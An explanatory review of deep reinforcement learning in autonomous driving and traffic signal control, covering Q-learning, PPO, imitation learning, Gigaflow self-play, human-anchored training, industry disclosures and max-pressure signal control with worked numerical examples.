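# Deep reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and traffic control: safety and value alignment

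## What does it mean for a learned policy to choose actions on the road?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns which actions to take by trying them and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. In deep RL, a neural network stores what is learned. Engineers use it in road transport to steer and brake cars, set traffic lights and choose the speed limits on electronic motorway signs. Congestion explains much of the interest. *Alleviating Road Traffic Congestion with Artificial Intelligence* (Sharon, 2021) cites urban studies in which delay at traffic lights made up 12 to 55 per cent of commuting time. The concern is safety, because a learned rule controls heavy moving vehicles, or the lights that keep them apart, and a mistake in training can cause a collision.

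### Forecasts and commands

Much of the machine learning in transport only makes predictions. A model might use this morning's detector counts to forecast that twelve cars will be waiting at a junction at 8:15. If eighteen turn up, the forecast was wrong by six, but it did not affect the traffic. A traffic operator can choose to act on the forecast or ignore it.

A prescriptive method outputs an action to carry out. When a traffic controller outputs "north-south green", the light turns green for the north-south road. If that was a poor choice, the east-west queue grows, and a few seconds later the controller's next input includes the longer queue. Engineers who retrain the controller on its own detector records are therefore training it on traffic that its earlier choices helped to produce.

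Testing is harder for the same reason. Engineers can test a traffic forecast against last year's records because the forecast does not affect the traffic. They cannot test a new signal controller this way, because the records only show how queues grew under the old timings. If the new controller would have changed a light ten seconds earlier, the records do not show what would have happened next. Engineers call a setup closed loop when the controller's actions change what it observes next, and open loop when they compare its outputs with a fixed recording.

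### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out. At each time step, the controller (the "agent") receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The environment is everything outside the agent, and a set of probabilities describes how likely it is to produce each next state and reward, given the current state and action.

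"Markov" adds the condition that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the law sets a minimum length for a green light, for example, a state that lists the queues but omits how long the light has been green fails this condition. The condition rarely holds in full on a real road, since a lorry can hide a cyclist from every sensor on the car. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore treats driving as a partially observed process, in which the car receives sensor readings but not the true state.

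Designers also have to decide what counts as an action. In the textbook chapter's driving example, the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, or the choice of where to go. A signal controller usually picks from a handful of phases, which are sets of traffic movements that can have green together. A driving policy may output steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second.

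The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of rewards over a trip or period, and training tries to maximise it. Usually the sum shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. How far ahead the policy looks also depends on how long each step lasts. For a policy that acts 20 times a second, a crash two seconds away is 40 steps off. The penalty for that crash shrinks to about 1.5 per cent of its face value with γ = 0.9 but keeps 67 per cent with γ = 0.99, so the choice of γ can determine whether braking early is worth it.

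The Q-value of a state-action pair is the expected return from taking that action in that state and following the policy from then on.

### One junction, worked through

Signal control fits this description. In the usual set-up, as Sharon describes it, the state consists of the approaching vehicles and the current signal, each action is a set of phases that do not conflict, and the goal is to minimise the total delay to vehicles. In a simple version with two roads, six cars are waiting north-south and two east-west. In each step, one more car arrives on each road, and a green light clears up to five cars. The reward is minus the total number of cars still queuing.

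| Action | North-south queue | East-west queue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south green | 6 + 1 − 5 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | −5 |
| East-west green | 6 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | −7 |

North-south green wins on the immediate reward. The controller, though, needs the action with the best return, and that also depends on the queues each choice leaves behind. Q-learning handles this by keeping an estimate of every Q-value and correcting it after each step:

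new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of each correction to apply. Suppose the stored value for north-south green in this state is −20, and the best stored value in the next state, with queues of 2 and 3, is −15. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The new estimate is −5 + 0.9 × (−15) = −18.5, which is 1.5 higher than the stored value. The update adds a tenth of that gap, 0.15, so the stored value becomes −19.85.

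Unlike real junctions, this one is small enough to solve by hand. A road on red always gains a car, so the total number of cars can never fall below one, and the best sequence of greens brings it down to one within a few steps. The exact Q-values are −15.8 for north-south green and −19.51 for east-west green. The update moved the estimate only slightly toward its exact value.

Suppose the stored value for east-west green were already exact, at −19.51. A controller that always took the action with the highest stored value would give green to east-west, the worse choice, and would never gather the experience that corrects its estimate for north-south. Four updates like the one above would put north-south ahead, but only if the controller sometimes tried it. Trying actions that don't currently look best is called exploration, and all RL needs some form of it. On live roads, Sharon warns, exploration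 can lead to unacceptable safety violations, which is a large part of why developers train in simulators.

### Learning values, or adjusting the policy itself

Q-learning is a value-based method, which means that it learns to estimate how good each action is, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. A real junction has far too many states to list in a table, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the values. Sharon describes this as the common approach for traffic signals. The update uses the best next action whether or not the controller took it, so the method can learn from old data or another controller's data. Researchers call this off-policy learning.

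Deep Q-learning suits a choice among four traffic-signal phases better than a choice of steering angle, because a steering angle can take infinitely many values and finding the best one is itself a search problem. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that deep Q-learning worked well on video games with a few discrete buttons but had not been shown to perform well on the standard tests of continuous control.

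Their own method, PPO, is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs probabilities over actions, the policy runs for a while, and training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. The difference between an action's outcome and the expected outcome is called its advantage. Most policy-gradient methods, including PPO, also train a value estimate to predict the expected outcome, but the policy chooses the action.

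A large update based on a limited batch of data can ruin the policy, which then collects the next batch. PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy braked with probability 0.50 in some situation and braking went well, there is no gain from raising that probability above 0.60 in that round. By design, the limit doesn't apply to changes that make the estimated result worse, which are penalized in full.

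Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The same method without a limit on the update averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended up far worse than the untrained policy it started from.

PPO handles both discrete and continuous actions, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. It is on-policy, meaning that it explores by sampling from the latest version of its own policy, so in practice it needs fresh experience for every round of training. Collecting that experience would be slow and dangerous on a real road, but in a fast simulator it mostly takes computing time.

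### Copying human drivers

Most driving policies learn by copying recorded human driving rather than by trial and error. This approach, called imitation learning, is dominant because it scales well to large recorded datasets, according to *DriveMLP* (2026). In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network receives what the car's sensors recorded and learns to output what the driver did. Technically this is a prediction problem, so developers can score the network by how closely its outputs match the driver's actions.

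A policy trained on recordings of human driving learns only from situations that a competent driver got into. When the policy drives, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the recorded path, in a position the human seldom occupied. The network has had little data from such positions, so its next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. If errors did not compound, the figure would be Tε.

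The gap between Tε and T²ε is large at driving speeds. Kieto (2026) points out in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that a policy acting 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions a minute. With an error rate ε of one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.12 mistakes a minute and T²ε is 144.

Ross and colleagues showed the effect in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls. The laps were much alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In their remedy, DAgger, the half-trained policy drives, the expert gives the correct steering for each situation it reached, and the policy is trained again with those answers added to the data. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off. With DAgger, the worst case grows with T instead of T² for policies whose mistakes the expert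 could quickly recover from.

How much of this worst case shows up in practice is less settled.

- *With continuous actions it can be worse.* *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) contains a proof that in some harmless-looking problems the cost of imitation exceeds the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Steering is continuous, though the proof establishes that such problems exist and leaves open whether ordinary driving is one.
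- *The cause may be a poor match between learner and expert.* In simulated-body tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behaviour cloning got markedly worse over longer runs, while earlier work on similar tasks, with a learner able to represent the expert's policy exactly, had found little such effect. More data would not cure a mismatch of that kind. I'd expect it to matter for cars, since a human driver responds to cues that the sensors miss.
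- *Simple copying can go a long way on an empty road.* Kieto trained a small policy on about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot in CARLA, an open simulator. In Kieto's runs it drove for hours without a collision, but with no other traffic, and Kieto classes the result as observed rather than measured.

Copying has another weakness, which *DriveMLP* calls causal confusion: the network learns a correlation in the recordings that isn't the reason for the driver's action. For example, a network could achieve very low error on recorded data by learning to brake whenever the car is already slowing, because the two occur together there, and so miss the pedestrian who caused both.

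Closed-loop training addresses the cause of these problems, because the policy experiences the consequences of its own mistakes while it is still learning. DAgger does this but needs an expert to label each unfamiliar situation. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) observes that RL methods need no expert but rely on hand-written rewards.

### True objectives and proxy rewards

What the policy learns depends on its reward, which for the junction was minus the total queue. People who use the junction also want no crashes, tolerable waits, and enough time to cross on foot. The true objective is what designers and those affected want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the measurable stand-in used in training.

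A queue count is a convenient proxy because road detectors can supply it, but it leaves out pedestrians. It also scores queues of 2 and 3 cars the same as queues of 5 and 0, no matter how long the cars have waited. The textbook chapter advises rewarding the goal itself, not the steps thought to lead to it, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. The goal of driving, however, is hard to express as a number.

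Anyone who puts a learned policy on the road has to establish separately whether the policy earns its reward safely, including in situations that training never covered, and whether the reward matches what people want. For example, a car whose reward everyone agrees on could still steer badly the first time it drives on snow, and a signal controller could keep queues as short as possible but leave pedestrians waiting for hours.

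## How do self-driving cars learn to drive by reinforcement?

Developers use RL for driving in two main ways. In self-play, a policy starts with random behaviour in a simulator where the other road users are copies of it, and it learns entirely from reward. In fine-tuning, a model first learns to copy recorded human driving, and RL then corrects it in closed loop. Researchers have described self-play in far more detail, but have tested it mostly in simulation. Companies give few details about their own training, but what they describe looks more like fine-tuning.

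### Gigaflow: self-play from scratch

Researchers at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator for very large-scale self-play. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy without any human driving data. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors and simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, in under ten days. It costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km.

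Training goes like this:

1. The simulator picks one of eight CARLA road maps, which it stretches and mirrors to get 128 variants. It places up to 150 road users at random and gives each a destination, sometimes with waypoints on the way.
2. It draws a size, a set of handling characteristics and a set of reward weights for each road user. A small, nimble one stands in for a pedestrian and a long one for a lorry.
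3. Every 0.3 seconds of simulated time, each road user receives its own speed and lane position, the nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the positions and velocities of up to 20 neighbours. It does not receive the neighbours' destinations. It then picks one of 12 actions, each of which changes its forward and sideways acceleration.
4. One neural network controls everybody, and PPO updates it with everybody's experience.

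The reward has nine terms. A road user earns 1 point for each waypoint and for the destination. It loses points for colliding, leaving the road, running a red light, harsh acceleration, reversing, and poor lane-keeping. The reward also includes small terms for speed and elapsed time.

The weights on most of these reward terms are random. The collision penalty, for example, is a weight between 0 and 3 plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s, a driver that drew a weight of 0 loses 1 point in a crash, which it can earn back at the next waypoint. A driver that drew 3 loses 4 points. Because the weights vary, some simulated drivers run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver receives its own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to cope without knowing which neighbours are reckless. After training, engineers can make the same network drive carefully by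 setting weights that favour caution.

The discount factor is 0.999, so with steps of 0.3 seconds a crash two minutes away still counts for 67 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Most driving teaches the network very little, because it is uneventful and the advantage of any action is close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded every sample whose advantage was below 1 per cent of the recent maximum. This removed about 80 per cent of the data and made training 2.3 times as fast. In a smaller experiment, the policy trained this way also performed better than one trained on all the data.

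Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars got through every time.

### What the Gigaflow results measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded urban scenes and adds scripted traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. On Longest6, a set of long routes in CARLA, it scored 92, against 83 for the best earlier driver when the researchers ran it themselves. On Waymax, a simulator based on scenes that Waymo's cars recorded, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged that only five were both avoidable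 and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a scripted vehicle drove into the car, or the scene began with two road users already touching. These were the researchers' own judgments, though they published videos of the collisions.

In the paper's best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. The test took place in Gigaflow itself, in calmer conditions than training. The researchers limited traffic to 50 vehicles and removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement. They also let drivers make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. Copies of the same policy, all with the cautious weights, drove every vehicle.

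For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. The figures are hard to compare because the simulated count includes light contacts that nobody would report to the police, while the simulated drivers never meet ice, a failed sensor or a drunk driver. The 3 million km figure is good evidence that the policy drives well among copies of itself, but weak evidence of how it would drive among people. The researchers say that claims about the physical world must wait until the policy is transferred to real vehicles.

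### Cameras and more varied traffic

Gigaflow gives its policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. This is part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator a policy was trained in and the road it runs on. Two projects from 2026 extended self-play to camera views in different ways.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator, Gigapixel, that draws each car's view with vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips. In their test with a small network, RL directly from these images needed about 3,000 times as many steps to reach a given score as a method based on DAgger that used another policy as the expert.

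The researchers therefore used RL only for a small "teacher" policy that receives exact positions, as in Gigaflow. The camera policy then drove all the cars in the simulator, and the teacher supplied the correct path for each situation the cars encountered. Finally, they retrained only the part of the network that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and simple drawings of the same scene. This kept the driving behaviour intact while the network learned to recognise real streets.

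A teacher with perfect information can mislead its student. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student has to copy the braking without seeing the reason for it. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a policy with PPO directly on simple camera images, using a renderer fast enough to make that practical. The policy learned over 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km. It drove nearly as well as a version given exact positions, and it slowed down where something blocked its view. They have so far tested it only on rendered images and left real cameras for later work.

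Other researchers have worked on making training traffic more varied. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses real road maps but generates everything that happens on them, including parked lorries, crashed cars, roadworks and people crossing mid-block, so one map can supply any number of different scenes. Its policy scored 94.19 on the nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8, and learned to drive on the left on maps where that is the rule. Gigaflow moves every road user, including pedestrians, with the same simplified car model, whereas *SHRED* (2026) reports using separate movement models and rewards for cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

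### Driving that people cannot anticipate

In self-play, a driving policy trains in a simulator among copies of itself, so it can settle on any convention the copies share, whether or not human drivers follow it. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if every car does the same. Likewise, the copies can adopt any shared rule for who goes first when two cars reach a narrow gap together. On a real road, the policy meets human drivers, who may expect different conventions.

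A simple reward is enough to teach a policy to drive competently in simulation when copies of it control the other vehicles. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, gave 1 point for reaching a destination and deducted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. In 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on, 99.8 per cent of the vehicles reached their destinations, and under 0.8 per cent collided or left the road. But a reward like this has no terms for following distance, giving way or which side to drive on.

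Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested a similar policy among replayed recordings of human drivers. The policy tended to squeeze through narrow gaps and drive very fast. They attribute the speed to discounting, which favours arriving as early as possible, whereas a person only wants to arrive on time.

Gigaflow responded by adding more terms to the reward and surrounding the policy with unpredictable neighbours, but this can fall short. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) rebuilt the method to drive in Tartu, Estonia, and found that its policies still relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

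The other answer is to anchor self-play to human data. Human-regularised PPO, which Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky introduced in 2024, does this in two stages. A network first learns by behaviour cloning, and developers freeze it. This is the anchor. The driving policy then trains by self-play with PPO, but pays a penalty whenever its action probabilities differ from the anchor's. In the version that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2026, the penalty is λ × D, where λ is a weight and

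D = Σ p(anchor) × ln( p(anchor) / p(policy) )

with the sum running over all the possible actions. Suppose that another car is approaching a junction, and the anchor would give way with probability 0.9 and go with probability 0.1. For a policy that gives way with probability 0.2, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. For a policy that gives way with probability 0.8, it is about 0.04. The reward still counts, so the policy can depart from the human habit if following it would cause a crash.

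Unlike plain behaviour cloning, this method compares the policy with the anchor in the situations the policy gets into. The 2026 experiment tested how much human driving data the anchor needs. Each policy trained on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, and then drove one car in each of 10,000 recorded scenes while the other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Training | Human driving data | Caused a collision | Left the road |
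|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation with closed-loop correction | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of human driving data as an anchor, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions than with self-play alone. The remaining collisions were also milder. Of these, 2 per cent involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23 per cent under self-play alone. But the anchored policies left the road about twice as often, which the researchers' headline figures do not reflect. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies caused a collision 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time. The other road users in the test were recordings that could not react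 to the car, so the test only approximates driving among people.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a much stronger anchor, a large model of human driving that was trained on Waymo's recordings and sees the whole scene. The policy itself sees only its surroundings. It was penalised for differing from the anchor and rewarded for each action to which the anchor gave a high probability. On a Waymo benchmark that measures realism by comparing simulated driving with human recordings, plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The anchor scored 0.766, but it is about 50 times as large as the policy and ran about a tenth as fast. Most of SPACeR's improvement came from the penalty. The reward alone made the driving less varied and barely more realistic.

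Chang and colleagues point out that the realism score can penalize legal driving that differs from what the recorded driver did. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the benchmark marked down the simulated car for legally driving straight on. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either. In the 2026 experiment, the imitation model was the most realistic of the three kinds of policy but caused more collisions than anchored self-play.

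It is unclear whether self-play needs human data. Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero, which uses none, came close to the strongest method anchored to human data on the realism benchmark. Many of the agents it trains with follow hand-written rules, so the policy can't rely on conventions that only its copies share. Human data may be an easier alternative to varied training agents and a carefully tuned reward, but none of these experiments tested a policy on the road among people who could be surprised by it.

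### Correcting a policy that already imitates people

Fine-tuning first trains a model on human data and then uses RL to correct the mistakes left by imitation, whereas anchored self-play starts with RL and uses human data to constrain it. One practical reason to start with human data is that training a large camera-based model from random behaviour over billions of steps would take too much compute. The model can instead learn ordinary driving from recordings, so RL only has to improve a policy that already stays in its lane.

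In a typical setup, developers take a moment from a recorded drive and let the model drive on from there in a simulator. They run the same moment several times, and the runs differ because the model samples its actions from probabilities. A reward function scores each run, and training makes the actions in the better runs more likely. A method called GRPO compares each run's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need the separately trained value estimate that PPO uses.

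Suppose a van ahead brakes hard, and the model drives the scene four times. In the first two runs it stops in time and scores 1 point each. In the third it swerves off the road, and in the fourth it hits the van, so each of those runs scores −1. The average score is 0, so training makes the braking in the first two runs more likely and the actions in the other two less likely.

Imitation gives a much cruder signal here. If the score is the distance from the human driver's path, stopping a metre short of where the human stopped scores the same as stopping a metre beyond it, against the van's bumper. Developers can also correct an imitation model in closed loop without any reward, by pulling it back towards the recording whenever it drifts. The imitation model in the table above was corrected this way.

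RL should help most in rare, dangerous situations, because recordings contain few of them and a policy causes many while it learns. Rowe and colleagues made a relevant comparison, although their RL teacher was trained by self-play, not fine-tuning. They trained one version of a camera-based network, DrivoR, to copy recorded human driving and another version of the same network to copy the RL teacher in closed loop.

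In one scene, the car ahead slowed to a stop. The version trained on recordings kept going straight and hit it. The version with the RL teacher slowed down, waited until the car ahead had stopped, and then steered around it. In another scene, the self-driving car started close to the edge of the road, and only the version with the RL teacher steered back into the lane. Over the whole test set, in a simulator that reconstructs real streets, the version with the RL teacher scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the version trained on recordings. A simpler version of the network, which plans a single path instead of choosing among 64, gained more from the RL teacher, improving from 20.7 to 33.2.

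The result reversed in the hardest group of scenes, in which other vehicles try to cause a crash. The version trained to imitate recordings scored 32.5 and the one with the RL teacher 21.6. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitating version tended to drive fast and outran its attackers, while the other gave way to them and often got stuck. The average impact speeds across all the scenes support this, at 5.27 m/s for the imitating version and 1.95 m/s for the other. A car at the higher speed has about seven times the kinetic energy. Getting stuck is still a failure, and on a busy road it can create a hazard.

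Rowe and colleagues also trained the simpler network in Gigapixel in three ways. It scored 18.6 with plain copying, 30.1 with closed-loop training for one car in recorded traffic, and 33.2 with closed-loop training for every car. This suggests that most of the gain came from letting the network make mistakes during training and learn the right response to them. RL's contribution was a teacher that could supply that response in situations no human had recorded.

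### What companies disclose

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, gives a detailed account of the RL behind its service in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). It describes three models: the Driver, which plans the car's path; the Simulator, which generates traffic and sensor data; and the Critic, which judges the quality of the driving. Waymo adapted all three from one large model. These versions are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

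Waymo says that RL powers what it calls the inner learning loop, in which the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In an outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records of real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The Simulator and the Critic then test the retrained Driver, and Waymo releases it only after a separate safety review. In the car, another layer checks each path the Driver proposes.

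Waymo does not give the reward formula, the RL algorithm or the share of the Driver's skill that comes from RL. It says that it used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds them. A reasonable guess is that the Driver starts from imitation and that the reward penalises collisions and traffic violations. Such penalties would be easy to compute from the model's list of objects and road map, which Waymo says provide feedback for RL.

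Waymo presents the shared origin of the three models as a strength, but it could also be a weakness. If the underlying model misjudges some unusual kind of road user, the Simulator might portray that road user wrongly and the Critic might miss the error. Real trips and the safety review offer some protection, but Waymo has not published enough detail to show how much.

NVIDIA, which sells computers and software to carmakers, describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 32 billion parameters, in its 2026 post *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The model takes in camera views from all around the car and outputs a path, a high-level action such as "yield" and a written explanation. NVIDIA says that it used RL after the initial training, but not which reward it used. The post also announces AlpaGym, open-source software for fine-tuning driving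 models with the RL algorithm GRPO in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. AlpaGym comes with default reward functions. The post doesn't say whether NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super in AlpaGym.

NVIDIA offers these products to developers, who might use the large model to label recordings or to train a smaller model for a car. The post is therefore evidence that the tools exist, but it doesn't show which cars on the road learned with them.

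Companies publish the reward functions of research policies. Apple's researchers list every term of Gigaflow's reward and the range of every weight, and Applied Intuition, a supplier of simulation software, does much the same for TerraZero. Neither paper links its policy to a car the public can ride in.

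## How does reinforcement learning control traffic signals, and does it hold up in unfamiliar traffic?

A traffic signal is simpler to control than a car because the controller chooses from a short list of options every few seconds, and a separate unit can stop conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time. In simulation, learned signal controllers usually beat fixed timetables and sometimes beat the better systems now in use. Their advantage can shrink or disappear when traffic differs enough from what they trained on, and very few have run at real junctions.

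### How signals work today

The simplest traffic signals, called fixed-time signals, follow preset plans regardless of current traffic. Engineers use past traffic counts to write a plan for each part of the day and week. Each plan sets the cycle length (the time it takes to go through every phase once), the split (each phase's share of the cycle) and, where junctions are close together, the offset (the time between one junction's green and the next junction's). A good offset lets a group of cars meet one green after another, which is called a green wave.

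An actuated signal detects vehicles, often with wire loops under the road surface. Each phase has a minimum and a maximum green time. After the minimum, the light stays green until a gap opens in the arriving traffic or the maximum is reached.

Adaptive systems such as Britain's SCOOT and Sydney's SCATS use detector data to adjust cycle lengths, splits and offsets across a network. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) cites travel-time improvements of up to 10 to 20 per cent when engineers calibrate the systems properly. However, *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that their communication and computing load grows with the network and that a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area.

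The size of any reported improvement depends on which of these systems it is measured against. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) observe that RL studies often compare mainly with fixed-time signals, although actuated control is the normal practice. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA* (2023), a white paper from a German project that deployed a learned controller on the street, a hand-made fixed-time plan can be very good when it is new but fits less and less well as traffic changes. The five towns that worked with the project listed signals that had been in operation for up to 29 years.

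### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is the usual non-learning baseline in RL research on traffic signals. It needs no central computer or traffic forecast. Each junction compares the queues on the roads leading in with the queues on the roads leading out, and gives green where the difference is greatest. The idea comes from radio networks, where it is used to choose which link sends data next.

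The controller first gives each movement, from road l to road m, a weight:

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) × x(m,p)

Here x(l,m) is the number of cars waiting to make the movement. The sum is the average queue that they would join at the next junction, with r(m,p) the share of cars on road m that continue to road p. The pressure of a phase adds up the weights of its movements, each multiplied by c(l,m), the number of cars that can cross in one step of green:

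P = Σ c(l,m) × w(l,m)

The phase with the highest pressure gets the green. In this example, each phase serves a single movement:

| | North-south | East-west |
|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting | 14 | 8 |
| Average queue ahead | 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Weight | 4 | 6 |
| Cars that can cross per step | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure | 20 | 30 |

East-west gets the green although its queue is shorter, because the north-south cars would only join another long queue. If the north-south road had a second lane and could send 10 cars across per step, its pressure would be 40 and it would get the green instead.

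In 2013, the transport researcher Pravin Varaiya proved that max-pressure can stop the queues in a road network from growing for ever if any way of running the signals can, leaving aside demand exactly at the network's limit. The proof follows the sum of the squared queue lengths. Under max-pressure, the expected change in this sum over one step is at most k − ε × (the size of the queues), where k and ε are positive constants. The sum therefore tends to fall once the size of the queues exceeds k/ε, and the long-run average size is at most k/ε. That bound can be very large, so the theorem does not guarantee short waits.

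The theorem also depends on a simplified model of traffic. In this model, queues take up no space, so a road never fills and blocks the junction behind it. Cars that leave one queue join the next immediately. Every turning movement has its own queue, and the proportions of cars turning each way are known and never change. The model also ignores the time that real signals lose whenever they change phase.

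Max-pressure has had few field tests. Al Asif and colleagues describe one in which a version based on travel times cut travel times by 4 per cent compared with optimised fixed timings. In another, at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, a related method generally reduced delays compared with fixed-time control, although it ignored queues on the roads ahead. Both controllers adapt to traffic without learning, by applying a fixed formula to new measurements. SCOOT and SCATS do the same in a more elaborate way.

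### Signal control as a learning problem

An RL controller replaces the formula with a neural network that developers train in a simulator, most often the open-source program SUMO. Designs differ in the network's inputs, available actions and reward function.

*Observations.* Kwesiga and colleagues give the controller the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current greens have lasted. Alsaqabi uses the number of halted vehicles and their total waiting time in each lane, plus the current phase and how long it has lasted. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, use 79 numbers per junction, including the speeds and distances of the two nearest vehicles in each group of lanes and the state of the neighbouring signals. A simulator provides all these data directly. Collecting them on a street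 may require cameras or radar, because a wire loop only detects vehicles at one point.

In the most flexible design, the controller can choose any phase as its action. Pei and colleagues offer eight phases, none of which contains conflicting movements, and every change of phase triggers a fixed five-second clearance interval of yellow followed by red in all directions. Kwesiga and colleagues offer eight permitted pairs of movements, as in a standard American signal controller. Before each choice, software determines which pairs the minimum green times and other rules allow and reduces the probability of choosing any other pair to almost zero. Alsaqabi keeps the phases in a fixed order and lets the network choose only the length of each green, from 15 to 60 seconds. In all three designs, the network therefore cannot change the clearance and minimum times. Such rules can also be enforced by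 correcting an unsafe choice after the network has made it, as discussed later with other safeguards.

Most reward functions penalise congestion. Kwesiga and colleagues add up the delay of every vehicle at the junction, divide by 300 seconds and make the result negative. Others penalise queue length, or penalise pressure so that the controller learns to even out the queues before and after the junction. Alsaqabi's reward combines a bonus for each car that gets through with penalties for queues and waiting time.

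Alsaqabi also retrained the controller with parts of the reward missing. Average delay rose by 10 per cent without the waiting-time penalty and by 17.5 per cent without the queue penalty. With only the bonus for cars getting through, delay reached 76.6 seconds per vehicle, compared with 49.1 seconds for a fixed-time signal. This is probably because nearly every car gets through eventually, so the bonus hardly distinguishes good timing from bad. In the main experiment, the three controllers served between 36,223 and 36,228 vehicles a day, although the worst caused almost twice as much delay as the best.

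### Many junctions at once

A single network could control every signal in a district, but the number of possible signal combinations grows quickly with the number of junctions. Nine junctions with eight phases each have 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations at every step. Most researchers therefore use multi-agent RL, in which each junction has its own controller that acts on local observations. Each controller must then learn while its neighbours, whose actions affect its traffic, are also changing as they learn.

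Parameter sharing makes training more efficient because all the junctions run copies of one network and pool their experience, as Gigaflow's simulated drivers do. Pei and colleagues train one policy for nine junctions this way. Their reward adds up the results across the whole grid, so a controller can't increase it by pushing its queue onto a neighbour. After training, each copy makes its decisions independently.

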